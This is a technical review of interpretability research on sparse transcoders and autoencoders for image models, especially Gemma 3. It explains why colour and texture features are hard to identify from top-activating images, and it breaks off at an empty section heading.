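# Recovering colour, texture and other low-level visual features from sparse transcoders

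## What a transcoder is and what counts as a low-level visual feature

A transcoder is a neural network that imitates one layer of a larger network. It has many more internal units than the layer it copies, but only a few are active on any given input. Researchers build transcoders because the original layer's units are hard to interpret one at a time, whereas many of a transcoder's units respond to something a person can recognise and name. The technique comes from the study of language models, but researchers have since applied it to image models, where a unit may respond to an object, such as a dog or a planet, or to something simpler, like a colour, a stripe pattern or the direction of an edge.

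The simpler properties have been harder to find. Researchers usually name a unit by looking for what the images that activate it most have in common. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders on the language-processing part of Google's Gemma 3 model. They reported in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* that they had no mature way to extract the patterns and colours they believe its early layers represent.

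### How a vision transformer processes an image

Most of the image models that researchers have studied in this way are vision transformers. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) adapted the transformer, which was designed for sequences of words, to images, changing it as little as they could. They turned each image into a sequence by cutting it into square patches. An image H pixels high and W pixels wide, cut into patches P pixels on a side, gives HW/P² patches. The model multiplies the pixel values of each patch by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed length, then adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's position to produce a token. A patch of 14 × 14 pixels in three colour channels holds 588 numbers, and the token starts out as a linear summary of them. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that the main components of the learned matrix look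 like plausible elementary patterns for describing the fine structure inside a patch.

The tokens then pass through a stack of blocks, and each block has two sublayers.

Each block starts with attention, the only step in the block that moves information between tokens. For every token, the model computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It compares the token's query with the keys of all the tokens, converts the similarities into weights that sum to one, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the value vectors. Several of these operations, called heads, run in parallel.

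The MLP (multilayer perceptron) comes second. It consists of two layers of weights with a nonlinear function between them, and it processes each token separately, with the same weights every time. Both sublayers add their output to the token's existing vector instead of replacing it. Leaving out a normalisation step, a block does this to a token vector h:

h′ = h + Attention(h, all tokens)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

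The usual name for this running sum is the residual stream.

A transcoder approximates the MLP and leaves attention unchanged. In an image model, a transcoder unit reads one token at a time, as the MLP does, but its response can depend on more than one patch because attention has already mixed information from other patches into that token. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image each attention head gathers information. They found that some heads draw on most of the image even in the lowest layers, while others draw mainly on nearby patches, and that the average distance grows with depth. So a token in an early block may still carry the colour of its own patch, along with some information about the rest of the image.

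### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

The obvious units to study in an MLP are its neurons, the individual numbers in its middle layer, but many neurons in real networks are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which each neuron fires only for one visual property, such as the colour red, a left-facing curve or a dog snout. Some neurons in real networks come close to this.

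Superposition is one explanation for why a single neuron responds to several properties. On this account, a network represents each property as a direction in the space of its neurons' activations. A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to each other, but it has room for many more if they only need to be close to right angles. The drawback is interference, which makes other properties look slightly present when one is present. Interference does little harm when each property is absent from most inputs, because two overlapping properties then seldom occur together, and a nonlinear function can cut off the small false signals. Any one neuron contributes to many of these directions, so it responds whenever any of the corresponding properties appears.

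Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in very small networks. They trained one network to store five properties in two dimensions. When the properties were common, it stored only the two most important, but when they were rare, it stored additional ones at overlapping angles. The researchers said it is unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Superposition remains a hypothesis about large models, though most work on sparse dictionaries takes it as a starting point.

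### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If activations really are sums of a few directions drawn from a large set, one can try to learn the set. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this by rebuilding a model's activation vectors from a small number of active units. A transcoder has the same form. In the version now common in work on images, both compute

z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc))

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

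Here x is a vector from the model, typically with a few hundred or a few thousand entries, and z is a much longer list of activations. W_enc and W_dec are learned matrices, and b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. TopK keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The entries of z are the features, which together make up the dictionary.

SAEs and transcoders are both trained to minimise the squared error ‖y − ŷ‖², but they have different targets y. An SAE reconstructs its input, so y = x. A transcoder takes the vector x that enters an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, so y = MLP(x). An SAE therefore describes what is present in the activations at some point in the model, while a transcoder describes what the MLP does with its input.

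Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), who worked out the method on language models in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, kept the number of active features low by adding a penalty on the total size of the activations to the training objective, rather than by using TopK. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) argue against that penalty because it requires tuning and pushes all activations towards zero, including those that ought to be large. With TopK, the researcher chooses how many features may be active. The ReLU then has almost no effect, since the k largest values are nearly always positive, and Gao and colleagues could not distinguish the training curves with and without it. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), which trains SAEs on the output of a vision model, uses the same order of operations but subtracts the decoder's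 offset from x before encoding.

Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, trained a separate transcoder for each layer. Each transcoder had 40,960 features, was trained on vectors of 2,560 numbers, and allowed 64 features to be active per token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a more elaborate variant for language models, in which a feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the output of every later MLP. Any transcoder only approximates the MLP, so researchers report the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the share of the variance in the MLP's output that the transcoder fails to reproduce. They also count dead features, which almost never fire.

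Much of what researchers know about visual features comes from SAEs, so it matters how well those results transfer to transcoders. Dunefsky and colleagues ran a small blind test on Pythia-410M, a language model. They shuffled together 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, then tried to interpret each one from the text that activated it most. They judged 41 of the transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of the SAE features. This suggests that transcoder features may be about as interpretable as SAE features, but the test covered only one layer of a text model, so it isn't direct evidence about colour or texture.

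### What turns a feature on and what it writes

Each transcoder feature has two vectors. Its encoder vector is a row of W_enc, and the dot product of this row with the model's input x determines how strongly the feature fires. Its decoder vector is a column of W_dec, which the transcoder scales by the feature's activation and adds to the output. One can therefore interpret a feature by what activates it or by what it adds to the output.

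An SAE feature also has an encoder vector and a decoder vector, but the decoder reconstructs the same vector that the encoder received, so interpretations based on the feature's inputs and its effects should broadly agree. In a transcoder, the encoder reads an MLP's input and the decoder predicts the MLP's output, so the two interpretations can differ. For example, a feature might fire on patches of coarse orange texture and write a direction that later layers use as evidence for a fox. It could be called a texture feature based on its inputs or an animal feature based on its effects, and I see no reason to call either label wrong.

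Researchers can sometimes tell what turns a feature on from the weights alone, without example sentences. Dunefsky and colleagues took one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, a language model, and computed the dot product of its encoder vector with the vector for every token in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are mostly endings of Polish surnames. This method has no direct counterpart for images. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prisma* that vision transformers have no fixed vocabulary of patches to check a feature against.

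### Low-level visual features

A low-level visual feature is a property of a small image region that one can describe without naming an object, such as colour, texture, line orientation or curvature. Finding one in a dictionary means finding a unit whose activation varies with it. The boundary is not sharp, because the same region might be described as "fine parallel hairs", which is a texture, or as "dog fur", which names part of an animal.

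The best-known examples come from convolutional networks, an older design in which each unit in the early layers depends on a small window of the image. By 2020 researchers had sorted the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers of one such network, InceptionV1, into families. The first layer consists mostly of colour-contrast detectors and Gabor filters, which respond to edges at a particular angle. Neurons in the second layer also detect edges, but their response depends less on the edge's exact position or which side is darker. Detectors for lines, tiny curves and textures appear in the third layer, and detectors for the absence of colour appear in the fourth. The fifth layer has detectors for object boundaries and crude heads, as well as neurons that still respond to simple arrangements of colour.

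Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on the same five layers and found that one of the neurons that fit no family split into separate features for brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrast and complex edge patterns. SAE features also filled several gaps in the orientations covered by the known curve-detecting neurons. Another neuron, which responded to curves in two very different orientations, split into a feature for each curve and a leftover feature for both. The leftover feature weakened as Gorton trained for greater sparsity. Gorton presents these as early examples, not a systematic survey. They show that a sparse dictionary can separate low-level properties that neurons mix together, at least for an SAE on a convolutional network.

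### Early layers of the encoder and early layers of the decoder

In a vision-language model, "early layer" can refer to an early layer of the vision encoder or of the language decoder, since each is a transformer with its own layers. The encoder turns the image into tokens. The decoder then receives those tokens together with the text and produces an answer.

Gemma 3 is the most common model in this work. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a vision encoder of about 400 million parameters, which the larger versions share and which stayed fixed while the decoder trained. The encoder splits an image of 896 × 896 pixels into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, giving a grid of 64 × 64, or 4,096 tokens. After the encoder, the model averages neighbouring tokens to reduce the grid to 16 × 16, and a linear projection converts the remaining 256 tokens to the width of the decoder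 (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). Each token that reaches the decoder therefore represents a block of 4 × 4 patches, or 56 × 56 pixels.

A token in the encoder's first block is still close to the pixels of one patch, while a token in the decoder's first block has been through every attention layer of the encoder and then the averaging. A feature in the decoder's first block can respond to red only if the encoder preserved the colour in its output, which is not guaranteed because nothing in the design reserves space for colour. There is also no reason to expect the decoder's early layers to repeat the progression from edges to curves that researchers found in InceptionV1.

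The existing dictionaries cover both encoders and decoders. Joseph and colleagues released transcoders for all layers of a version of CLIP, a vision encoder trained to match images with captions. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, trained SAEs on Gemma 3's encoder. The transcoders of Damianos and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues are in Gemma 3's decoder.

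### How researchers usually name a feature

Ferrando and colleagues give a clear account of the standard procedure, which they use as a baseline for their own method:

1. Run a dataset of images through the model and record the token vectors at the chosen layer.
2. Apply the dictionary's encoder to each vector, which gives the activation of every feature at every position.
3. For each feature, combine its activations across an image into a single score, usually by taking the mean.
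4. Rank the images by that score and keep the highest few. Ferrando and colleagues keep five.
5. Show these images to a vision-language model, with a prompt that asks for a description of the feature. The answer becomes the label.

A person can do the last step instead, as Dunefsky and colleagues did with text. Some variants direct attention to the relevant part of the picture. One hides all the patches where the feature is inactive, and another overlays a heatmap of its activation. Gorton sampled images from ten intervals between zero and the feature's maximum activation, because a label that fits the strongest examples may not fit the weaker ones.

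The ranking depends only on when the feature fires and doesn't use the decoder vector. For a transcoder, the resulting label therefore describes the feature's input, but not what the feature contributes to the model's computation. Ferrando and colleagues make a related criticism, that the method finds correlations, so the label can also include anything else the top images happen to share.

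## Why top-activating images often fail to show a colour or a texture

The clearest account of this failure comes from Yang and colleagues, who presented their work as a CVPR Findings poster in June 2026. They trained transcoders on every decoder layer of Gemma-3-4B to trace how an image leads the model to a particular word, such as how a picture of a red planet leads to "Mars". For each image, they had to interpret up to about 2,000 features.

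### How Yang and colleagues inspected features

Yang and colleagues ran 28,000 images and 10,000 passages of text through the model. Of the images, 18,000 came from ImageNet, which groups photographs by the object they show, and 10,000 came from the Cauldron, which pairs images with questions and answers. For each feature, they collected the examples that activated it most and recorded how often it fires, how strongly, and at which positions.

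Each image gives the decoder 256 tokens, so the collection holds about 7.2 million image tokens, but these provide less evidence than their number suggests. In text, one token and the words around it are often enough to explain an activation, whereas most images are too simple for every token to activate different features. According to Yang and colleagues, in unfavourable cases all 256 tokens of an image explain no more than a single text token. The analysis is also slow, taking about 20 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU, for the roughly 1,000 features behind one answer. At the size given in their training settings, the transcoders have about 5.6 million features in total, and Yang and colleagues analysed only those involved in the computations they were tracing.

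They also used attention rollout to make a heatmap for each image token, because people can't read image tokens the way they read text tokens. They took the last few attention layers of the vision encoder, kept the heads whose attention was most concentrated, and averaged those heads' attention weights within each layer. They added the identity matrix to each average to represent the part of a token that passes through unchanged, rescaled the rows to sum to one, and multiplied the layers' matrices together. In the resulting matrix, each token's row estimates how much that token drew on each part of the image.

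Each heatmap is calculated for a token, so the 48 features that can be active on that token in each layer all get the same map, even if one responds to a colour and another to an outline. The calculation also stops at the encoder's output, so it leaves out the effect of the decoder's attention. Yang and colleagues list the maps among the limitations of their work because some don't highlight a relevant region.

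They had more success when, while tracing the model's response to a photograph of a sea otter, they added 30 more sea otter pictures to the collection. With almost no extra work, they found the features much easier to interpret. This approach suits questions about sea otters but is a poor way to find a colour, because the otters share brown fur, a wet texture and a body shape, and often a background of water. A feature that responds to any one of these could rank the same pictures highest.

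Yang and colleagues write in the main text that early layers contain fine, local visual patterns, "down to digits or textures", but they admit in the supplement that they have no mature method for extracting such patterns, or colours, from those layers. Both statements can be true if they found a few such features in individual cases but had no reliable way to find the rest. The lower-layer example that best fits the main text is about digits. When the model was given an addition problem as an image, the image tokens activated a feature for a number between 0 and 5. The sentence in the main text is therefore weak evidence that anyone has identified a texture feature in these layers.

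The supplement also describes a planned follow-up, but none seems to have appeared by early December 2026. A different group, Damianos and colleagues, extended the work with transcoders on the same model. They studied which parts of an image support the words in a caption and how hallucinated answers differ from correct ones, but did not try to extract colour or texture.

Yang and colleagues say the difficulty arose because they could not identify consistent patterns across the example images. Several faults could produce that result, and they need different remedies.

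### One patch in a large picture

Suppose a feature responds to a short diagonal line and fires on one patch of a kitchen photograph. The standard display shows the whole kitchen, and the next image might be a whole harbour. The display doesn't indicate that the viewer should compare just one small patch of each image.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) documents this problem for SAEs on three vision encoders (CLIP, DINOv2 and a vision transformer trained to classify images). Features in the early layers often fired on only a few patches of an image, sometimes just one, which made the top image uninformative. Many of these features became interpretable once the display included the patch itself. For example, one first-layer feature fires on an L-shaped corner when the corner lines up with the patch grid, but not when the grid splits it across several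 patches. Someone comparing whole photographs would see corners in nearly all of them and would be unlikely to guess that alignment with the grid matters.

There is good evidence for this cause in SAEs on early encoder layers, although it comes from the experience of the people who annotated the features, not from a measured comparison of the two displays. Applying it to transcoders in Gemma 3's decoder is a reasonable extrapolation, because each of the 256 tokens there covers 0.4% of the image, so the relevant part is just as hard to see in a whole photograph.

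### Averaging over patches

The choice of images can go wrong before anyone looks at them. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on the second-to-last layer of a CLIP encoder that divides each image into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches. They chose each feature's reference images in the usual way, by ranking images on mean activation.

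A feature might fire at 8 on one patch of an image and at zero on all the others, but at 0.1 on every patch of a second image.

| Score for the image | One patch at 8 | Every patch at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over 196 patches | 0.041 | 0.1 |
| Number of patches above 0.05 | 1 | 196 |
| Maximum | 8 | 0.1 |

The second image has the higher mean, although the feature's strongest response there is eighty times weaker. The single patch would need an activation above 19.6 to reverse the order. The mean equals the share of patches on which the feature fires multiplied by its average activation on those patches, so a faint response over a large area can produce a higher mean than a strong response in a small one. Lim and colleagues also score whole images by counting the patches above a small threshold, regardless of how far each one exceeds it.

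Ranking images by their maximum patch activation corrects the order, but this helps little unless the display also marks the relevant patch, which is only 0.5% of the image.

Averaging harms features for corners, thin lines and small patches of texture much more than features that cover large areas. A feature for the blue of a clear sky can fire on half an image, so its average can stay high and its top images may show the colour well. The type of dictionary also matters. TopK tends to remove faint responses, so an activation of 0.1 on every patch should be less common in a TopK dictionary than in an SAE that relies on a sparsity penalty, like the one Lim and colleagues use.

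*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) still averages activations down to a 4 × 4 grid before choosing which SAE features to explain. If the model's grid is 16 × 16, each cell averages 16 tokens, so a lone activation of 8 becomes 0.5. The procedure then ranks the features by their mean activation across all images and keeps the top 200. A feature that fires strongly but only on small, scattered regions could fall outside the top 200 and go unexplained.

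The arithmetic is certain, but how often averaging changes a label is unknown. Ranking the same features both ways and comparing the labels could answer this. Averaging probably did not cause Yang and colleagues' failure, since they describe collecting the examples with the highest activation and they stored the position of the image tokens.

### Colour and object in the same photograph

In photographs, colour seldom varies by itself. Grass is usually green, and a photograph of a fox shows orange, fur and a particular outline together. If the top images for a feature are all lemons, the feature may respond to yellow, to a dimpled surface, to a rounded outline or to lemons. More photographs of ordinary lemons cannot show which, because they fit all four explanations.

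The association also exists inside vision models. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, tested whether an encoder represents an object's typical colour when the image contains no colour. They collected up to five pictures of each of 708 kinds of object and assigned each kind one of ten colour labels. They converted the pictures to greyscale and evened out the distribution of brightness, so that brightness would reveal less about the original colour. Then they trained linear probes, which are classifiers that use a weighted sum of a model's activations, to predict the typical colour. They tested each probe on kinds of object that were not in its training data.

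Across five encoders, the probes' accuracy at the best layer was between 40.2% and 43.8%. Always guessing the most common colour would have given 14%. Accuracy was 33 to 40 percentage points higher with the original colour images, so visible colour still accounts for much of the probes' accuracy on those images.

Chen and colleagues checked that no trace of the real colour survived the conversion to greyscale by repeating the test on pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue strawberry. The probes could recover the typical colour but not the unusual one. They also trained a second probe to identify the object. In the later layers of four of the encoders, the colour probe's prediction matched the typical colour of the object that the second probe predicted in roughly 55% to 65% of cases, so the predicted colour is linked to the object but not fully determined by it. Greyscale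 pictures also keep texture and material, which Chen and colleagues count as part of the object information that a probe can use, so texture is part of this link too.

The effect was generally weaker in the early layers of the encoders and grew towards the middle. This helps a little when looking for colour features early in an encoder, but not in the early layers of a decoder, which receive the encoder's finished output. In Molmo, a vision-language model, the probes predicted typical colour from greyscale images about as well at the first decoder layer as in the original CLIP encoder. In PaliGemma, whose encoder belongs to the same SigLIP family as Gemma 3's, accuracy in the decoder peaked at 43.2%.

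Chen and colleagues used probes on averaged patch vectors and did not train a sparse dictionary. Their results show that colour and object are entangled in the activations a dictionary learns from, but not that any particular feature mixes the two. Testing a single feature requires controlled images in which the colour changes and the object stays the same.

### Information that has moved between patches

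Attention mixes information between tokens, so a feature might fire on a patch of plain floor because of something elsewhere in the image. The floor would then mislead a viewer trying to work out what the feature responds to.

In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) looked for such cases in SAEs trained on each layer of a CLIP encoder. For each of the first 100 features in every layer, they compared by hand the patches where the feature fired with the patches that caused it to fire, as estimated by attribution. Mismatches were rare before layer 9, and those they did find involved the class token, an extra token that represents the whole image and has no location. The share of mismatched features was highest at layer 22, at about 14%.

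This cause is real, but it explains little of the trouble with colours and textures in early encoder layers. The counts come from manual judgements on a small sample, though the difference between early and late layers is large. Mismatches may matter more in early decoder layers, which come after all of the encoder's attention. In Gemma 3, the image tokens can also all attend to each other again in the decoder. None of the work discussed here counts mismatches for transcoder features in a decoder, so this remains a conjecture. However, Yang and colleagues report that the transcoder for decoder layer 11, where attention covers the full context, was harder to interpret than its neighbours, and they attribute this to the wider mixing of information.

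### What the strongest examples leave out

A feature can respond to a wide range of inputs even when its top-activating images are all similar. Suppose a feature responds to warm colours in general, but most strongly to saturated orange. In a collection with many photographs of foxes, its top five images might all be foxes, while bricks, sunsets and rust appear only among the weaker activations.

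The best evidence for this comes from text. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) compared labels based on the top examples of SAE features with labels based on examples from the whole activation range. The labels from top examples were more concise and specific, but they missed part of what the features respond to. The test revealed this because it drew equally from each tenth of the activation range, whereas testing only the strongest examples would have hidden it.

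*From What to How* (2025) measures how clear the features of SAEs on CLIP are by using a second CLIP model to assess the 20 images that activate each feature most. Clarity correlated more strongly with the average of a feature's five highest activations than with how often the feature fires or its overall average activation, so features with lower peaks tend to score as less clear. A score based on whole images might also undervalue a feature whose examples share only the colour of one patch, but the correlation does not show this.

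Top examples can also look coherent when the direction they come from was chosen at random. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews a 2021 experiment in which Bolukbasi and colleagues showed people the sentences that most activated various directions in BERT, a language model. The annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for the model's own coordinates, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. One coordinate supported three confident but incompatible descriptions, depending on which collection the sentences came from. This is partly because nearby points in the model's space tend to resemble each other, so the extreme examples along almost any direction will have something in common.

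If image models behave the same way, top images that all show dogs are weak evidence for a dog feature, and the label could depend on which image collection is used. Nearly two thirds of the images in the collection Yang and colleagues used come from ImageNet, where each photograph was included for the object it shows.

The images may also show little about what a feature does. *One-Step is Enough* (2024) applied SAEs to a text-to-image model. When the researchers activated features from one block without a prompt, the model produced texture-like pictures, but the researchers saw no connection between these and the features' top-activating images. Image generators differ considerably from vision encoders, but the same mismatch could occur in a transcoder.

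### The pull of object names

Even with the right images, the person or model that writes the label may name an object instead of a colour or texture. This is partly because of reporting bias, the tendency of writers to mention what is unusual and leave out what is obvious. Chen and colleagues cite this bias as a reason why text-only models have trouble learning the typical properties of objects. People writing a caption are more likely to mention a banana than to add that it is yellow, and a labelling model that learned from captions could learn the same bias.

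Chen and colleagues also showed three vision-language models greyscale pictures and asked what colour the object was. The correct answer was grey, which Molmo gave for 23.4% of the objects, PaliGemma for 17.3% and mPLUG-Owl for 14.9%. Chen and colleagues suggest that knowledge of the objects' usual colours, or a preference for certain answers, influenced the responses. A labelling model with the same weakness might describe a colour that the images do not contain. However, the models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better. They were also answering questions about single pictures, not naming features.

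Some automatic methods choose a label from a fixed list of words by using CLIP to match words with images. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* points out that these methods depend on what the list contains and what CLIP can represent. The paper also argues that many visual features are hard to describe in words at all, even when the images or patches show a clear pattern.

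People can name low-level features when the display helps them. In that study, the researchers annotated 6,600 SAE features using a display that included the most active patches, and found that colours and lines were common in the early layers. In a separate blind rating, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field generally judged early and late layers easier to interpret than middle ones. So the preference for object names is not fixed. Its contribution could be measured by giving several labellers the same images and asking half of them specifically about colour, pattern and line.

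### Features that respond to several things

A feature may also have more than one meaning, whereas in the cases so far it has one that the viewer misses. If it fires on red patches and also on fine grids, its top images will look inconsistent because they don't all share one property.

Damianos and colleagues studied transcoders on Gemma 3. Using 10,000 samples from a collection of captioned photographs, they counted how many different tokens activated each of the 40,960 features in a layer. Only 4 features were active for a single token, while 51.4% were active for between 21 and 100 tokens, and 45 were active for all 2,413. The researchers conclude that the features are not monosemantic, meaning they do not each stand for one thing.

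The count isn't enough to support that conclusion. A feature that represents only red should be active for "apple", "truck" and "shirt", so it would fail this test. The 45 features that fire on everything are stronger evidence of something other than a single visual property. A feature whose active patches fall into separate groups with nothing in common would be better evidence of mixing. The annotators of the 6,600 SAE features had a category for this case, so mixed features were a recognised possibility even when the patches were visible.

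Yang and colleagues offer two conjectures about the lower layers of Gemma 3's decoder, prompted partly by the behaviour of dead features during training. One is that the tokens arriving from the encoder are condensed, with many properties in superposition. The other is that separating those properties would take a much larger dictionary. If either is right, the existing features could each mix several properties, and displaying them differently would not make them clear.

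*iLens* (2026) lends some support to the idea that information in these layers is hard to read. It tested ways of decoding visual concepts, including the colours of simple shapes, from the intermediate layers of vision-language models. A method that uses the model's own later, nonlinear computation recovered more than linear readouts did, with a notable gap in the earlier layers. A transcoder feature also begins with a linear readout, the dot product with its encoder vector, so a single feature might have trouble isolating a colour that is hard to read linearly. But Chen and colleagues used trained linear probes to read an object's typical colour from Molmo's first decoder layer, so at least some colour information there is in a form a dictionary could use.

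## Checking that the dictionary contains the features

A better display cannot show a feature that the dictionary never learned. This may be why Yang and colleagues had trouble with colours and patterns. Several checks for missing features need no example images.

Even a perfect transcoder may lack a colour feature, because it learns only what the MLP adds to a token. The residual stream can carry colour information that the MLP doesn't use, in which case training a transcoder on that MLP would not favour a colour feature. An SAE trained on the residual stream could still learn one.

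### How much of the layer a transcoder reproduces

The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which divides the transcoder's squared error by the variance of the MLP's output:

FVU = Σ‖y − ŷ‖² / Σ‖y − ȳ‖²

Here y is the MLP's output for one token, ŷ is the transcoder's prediction, ȳ is the average output, and both sums run over tokens. An FVU of 0 means the predictions are perfect, and an FVU of 1 means they are no better than always predicting the average. Many papers instead report explained variance or R², which is 1 − FVU.

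Papers compute the variance in the FVU differently. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a separate average for each dimension of the vector. Yang and colleagues write their formula for single numbers, which leaves open whether one average covers all the dimensions. If it does, fixed differences between dimensions count as variance. The transcoder's offset can reproduce those differences by itself, which makes the FVU too low.

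The test data also vary. Yang and colleagues measure FVU on the same kind of data they train on. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) train transcoders for two vision encoders on photographs and test them on icons. Damianos and colleagues report an FVU of 0.049, which is a single average over all the layers of Gemma 3's decoder. Ding and colleagues' result for CLIP implies an FVU of 0.078, but these differences in method mean that the two figures do not show which transcoders are better.

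A transcoder can have a low FVU without capturing every visual property. If fine texture accounts for 1% of the variance in an MLP's output, a transcoder could miss it completely and still reach an FVU of 0.05. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial vectors from 3,200 known features, a few of them common and most of them rare, and trained four types of SAE on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The TopK type, which most of the work on images uses, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent, so an SAE is likely to miss a texture that appears in few training images.

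A replacement for the MLP can also have a lower FVU yet change the model's behaviour more. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares transcoders for Gemma 3 with a simpler substitute, which keeps only the MLP's most active neurons and applies a trained linear correction. The substitute had a much higher FVU but kept the model's predictions on text closer to the original. A useful further check is therefore to replace the MLP with the transcoder and see how the model's answers change.

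### Dead and duplicate features

The number of dead features depends on the threshold for firing and on how long one waits for a feature to fire. Yang and colleagues mark a feature as dead if it does not activate enough over an interval of training, and as active again if it later recovers. They tested dictionaries 32, 64 and 128 times the width of the model, or about 82,000, 164,000 and 328,000 features per layer. Dictionary size and layer both had a large effect on the share of dead features. Early decoder layers such as layer 3 had many more dead features than middle ones such as layer 15.

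Yang and colleagues offer two conjectures about these layers: that the tokens are compressed, and that the dictionary is too small. On the second, they argue that a dictionary too small to give each property its own feature may come to rely on a small group of mixed features that fire often, while the rest go unused. A dictionary could therefore be too small even though it has unused features.

The training procedure could also be responsible for the dead features. Yang and colleagues minimise only the reconstruction error, so a feature that never makes the top 48 receives no signal that could revive it. Joseph and colleagues added a term to prevent dead features when they trained SAEs on CLIP, and their results show that SAEs on early visual layers can have few of them. In their SAEs for image patches, at least 98% of features were alive at layer 0 and at layers 2 to 6, though only 45% were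 at layer 1. The added term may not be the reason, because those SAEs also let roughly 750 to 1,000 features fire per patch, which makes it easier for features to stay alive.

Yang and colleagues also saw many near-duplicate visual features firing together. They suspect that some properties extend over several layers, so each layer's transcoder has to learn them separately. Duplicates make a trace harder to read, but a duplicated colour feature is still in the dictionary. Copies in the same layer, however, compete with other features for the 48 places.

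### How many features may fire at once

The number of active features per token differs by a factor of more than 20 between studies. The table includes Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), who wrote *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*

| Transcoders | Part of the model | Token width | Features per layer | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Gemma 3 decoder | 2,560 | 82,000–328,000 | 48 |
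| Damianos and colleagues | Gemma 3 decoder | 2,560 | 40,960 | 64 |
| Chatzoudis and colleagues | CLIP encoder | 768 | 12,288 | 128 |
| Joseph and colleagues | CLIP encoder | 768 | 49,152 | 256–1,024 |
| Ding and colleagues | CLIP and DINOv2 encoders | 768 | 49,152 | 1,024 |

Ding and colleagues use 1,024 active features to describe a vector of 768 numbers. With more active features than dimensions, many different combinations can produce the same output, so accurate reconstruction is weak evidence that the transcoder has found the right one. Their transcoders explain 92.2% of the variance in CLIP and 98.0% in DINOv2. Replacing all 12 of CLIP's MLPs with transcoders lowers its accuracy on icons only from 74.3% to 72.9%. The transcoders therefore preserve most of the information CLIP needs to recognise the icons. But Ding and colleagues acknowledge that an individual feature may still mix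 several properties, and that the dictionary may omit relevant information.

About 5% of the CLIP features, or roughly 2,460 per layer, are active on any one image. CLIP turns each image into 50 tokens, and each token activates 1,024 features. If a feature counts as active when any token activates it, the average active feature fires on about 21 of the 50 tokens. The icons' plain backgrounds probably explain part of this. A feature that fires on so many tokens is hard to connect to a particular patch.

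Allowing only a few active features has its own drawback. Joseph and colleagues' SAEs on CLIP needed 500 or more active features per patch to match the explained variance of language SAEs, and SAEs limited to 64 or 128 still had polysemantic features. They suggest that CLIP may need so many partly because it represents an image with so few patches. Gemma 3's decoder receives 256 image tokens, so 500 features per CLIP patch would correspond to about 100 per Gemma token, twice as many as Yang and colleagues allow. This comparison is rough, and Damianos and colleagues' measurements suggest that more active features would help little. Their average FVU was 0.051 with 32 active features, 0.049 with 64 or 128, and 0.054 with 256. But these averages cover all layers, so they could hide a benefit in the early ones.

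### Early layers of vision encoders

Early layers are not always hard to reproduce. Chatzoudis and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on CLIP, the variant that Ameisen and colleagues use for language models. The prediction for layer j is a sum over the layers up to j:

ŷ_j = Σ_{i≤j} z_i W_{i→j}

Here z_i holds the feature activations at layer i, and W_{i→j} is the decoder from layer i to layer j. On CIFAR-100, the TopK version reached an R² of at least 0.96 at layers 0 and 11, and about 0.86 at layers 7 to 9. Layer 0 has no earlier features, so its prediction has the same form as an ordinary transcoder's. But CIFAR-100 photographs are only 32 × 32 pixels before enlargement, so they contain little fine texture.

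The replacement test gave a less favourable result. CLIP originally classified 61.65% of the CIFAR-100 images correctly, and accuracy hardly changed when Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced the MLPs of layers 7 to 11 for patch tokens. Accuracy fell to 54.20% when they replaced layers 3 to 11, and to 51.12% when they replaced every layer. Most of the loss came from adding layers 3 to 6, and layer 0 accounted for only half a point. Ordinary transcoders gave similar results.

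In one example, Chatzoudis and colleagues searched for training images whose features resembled those of a query photograph. When they used the class token's features from the shallow layers, they found images with similar colours and layout. The dictionary therefore seems to hold some colour information, although the search compared whole sets of features and did not identify a colour feature.

These results suggest that the many dead features in Gemma 3's early decoder layers are specific to the decoder, or to how Yang and colleagues trained their transcoders. The encoder seems a better place to start looking for colour and texture.

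### SAEs and transcoders on Gemma 3

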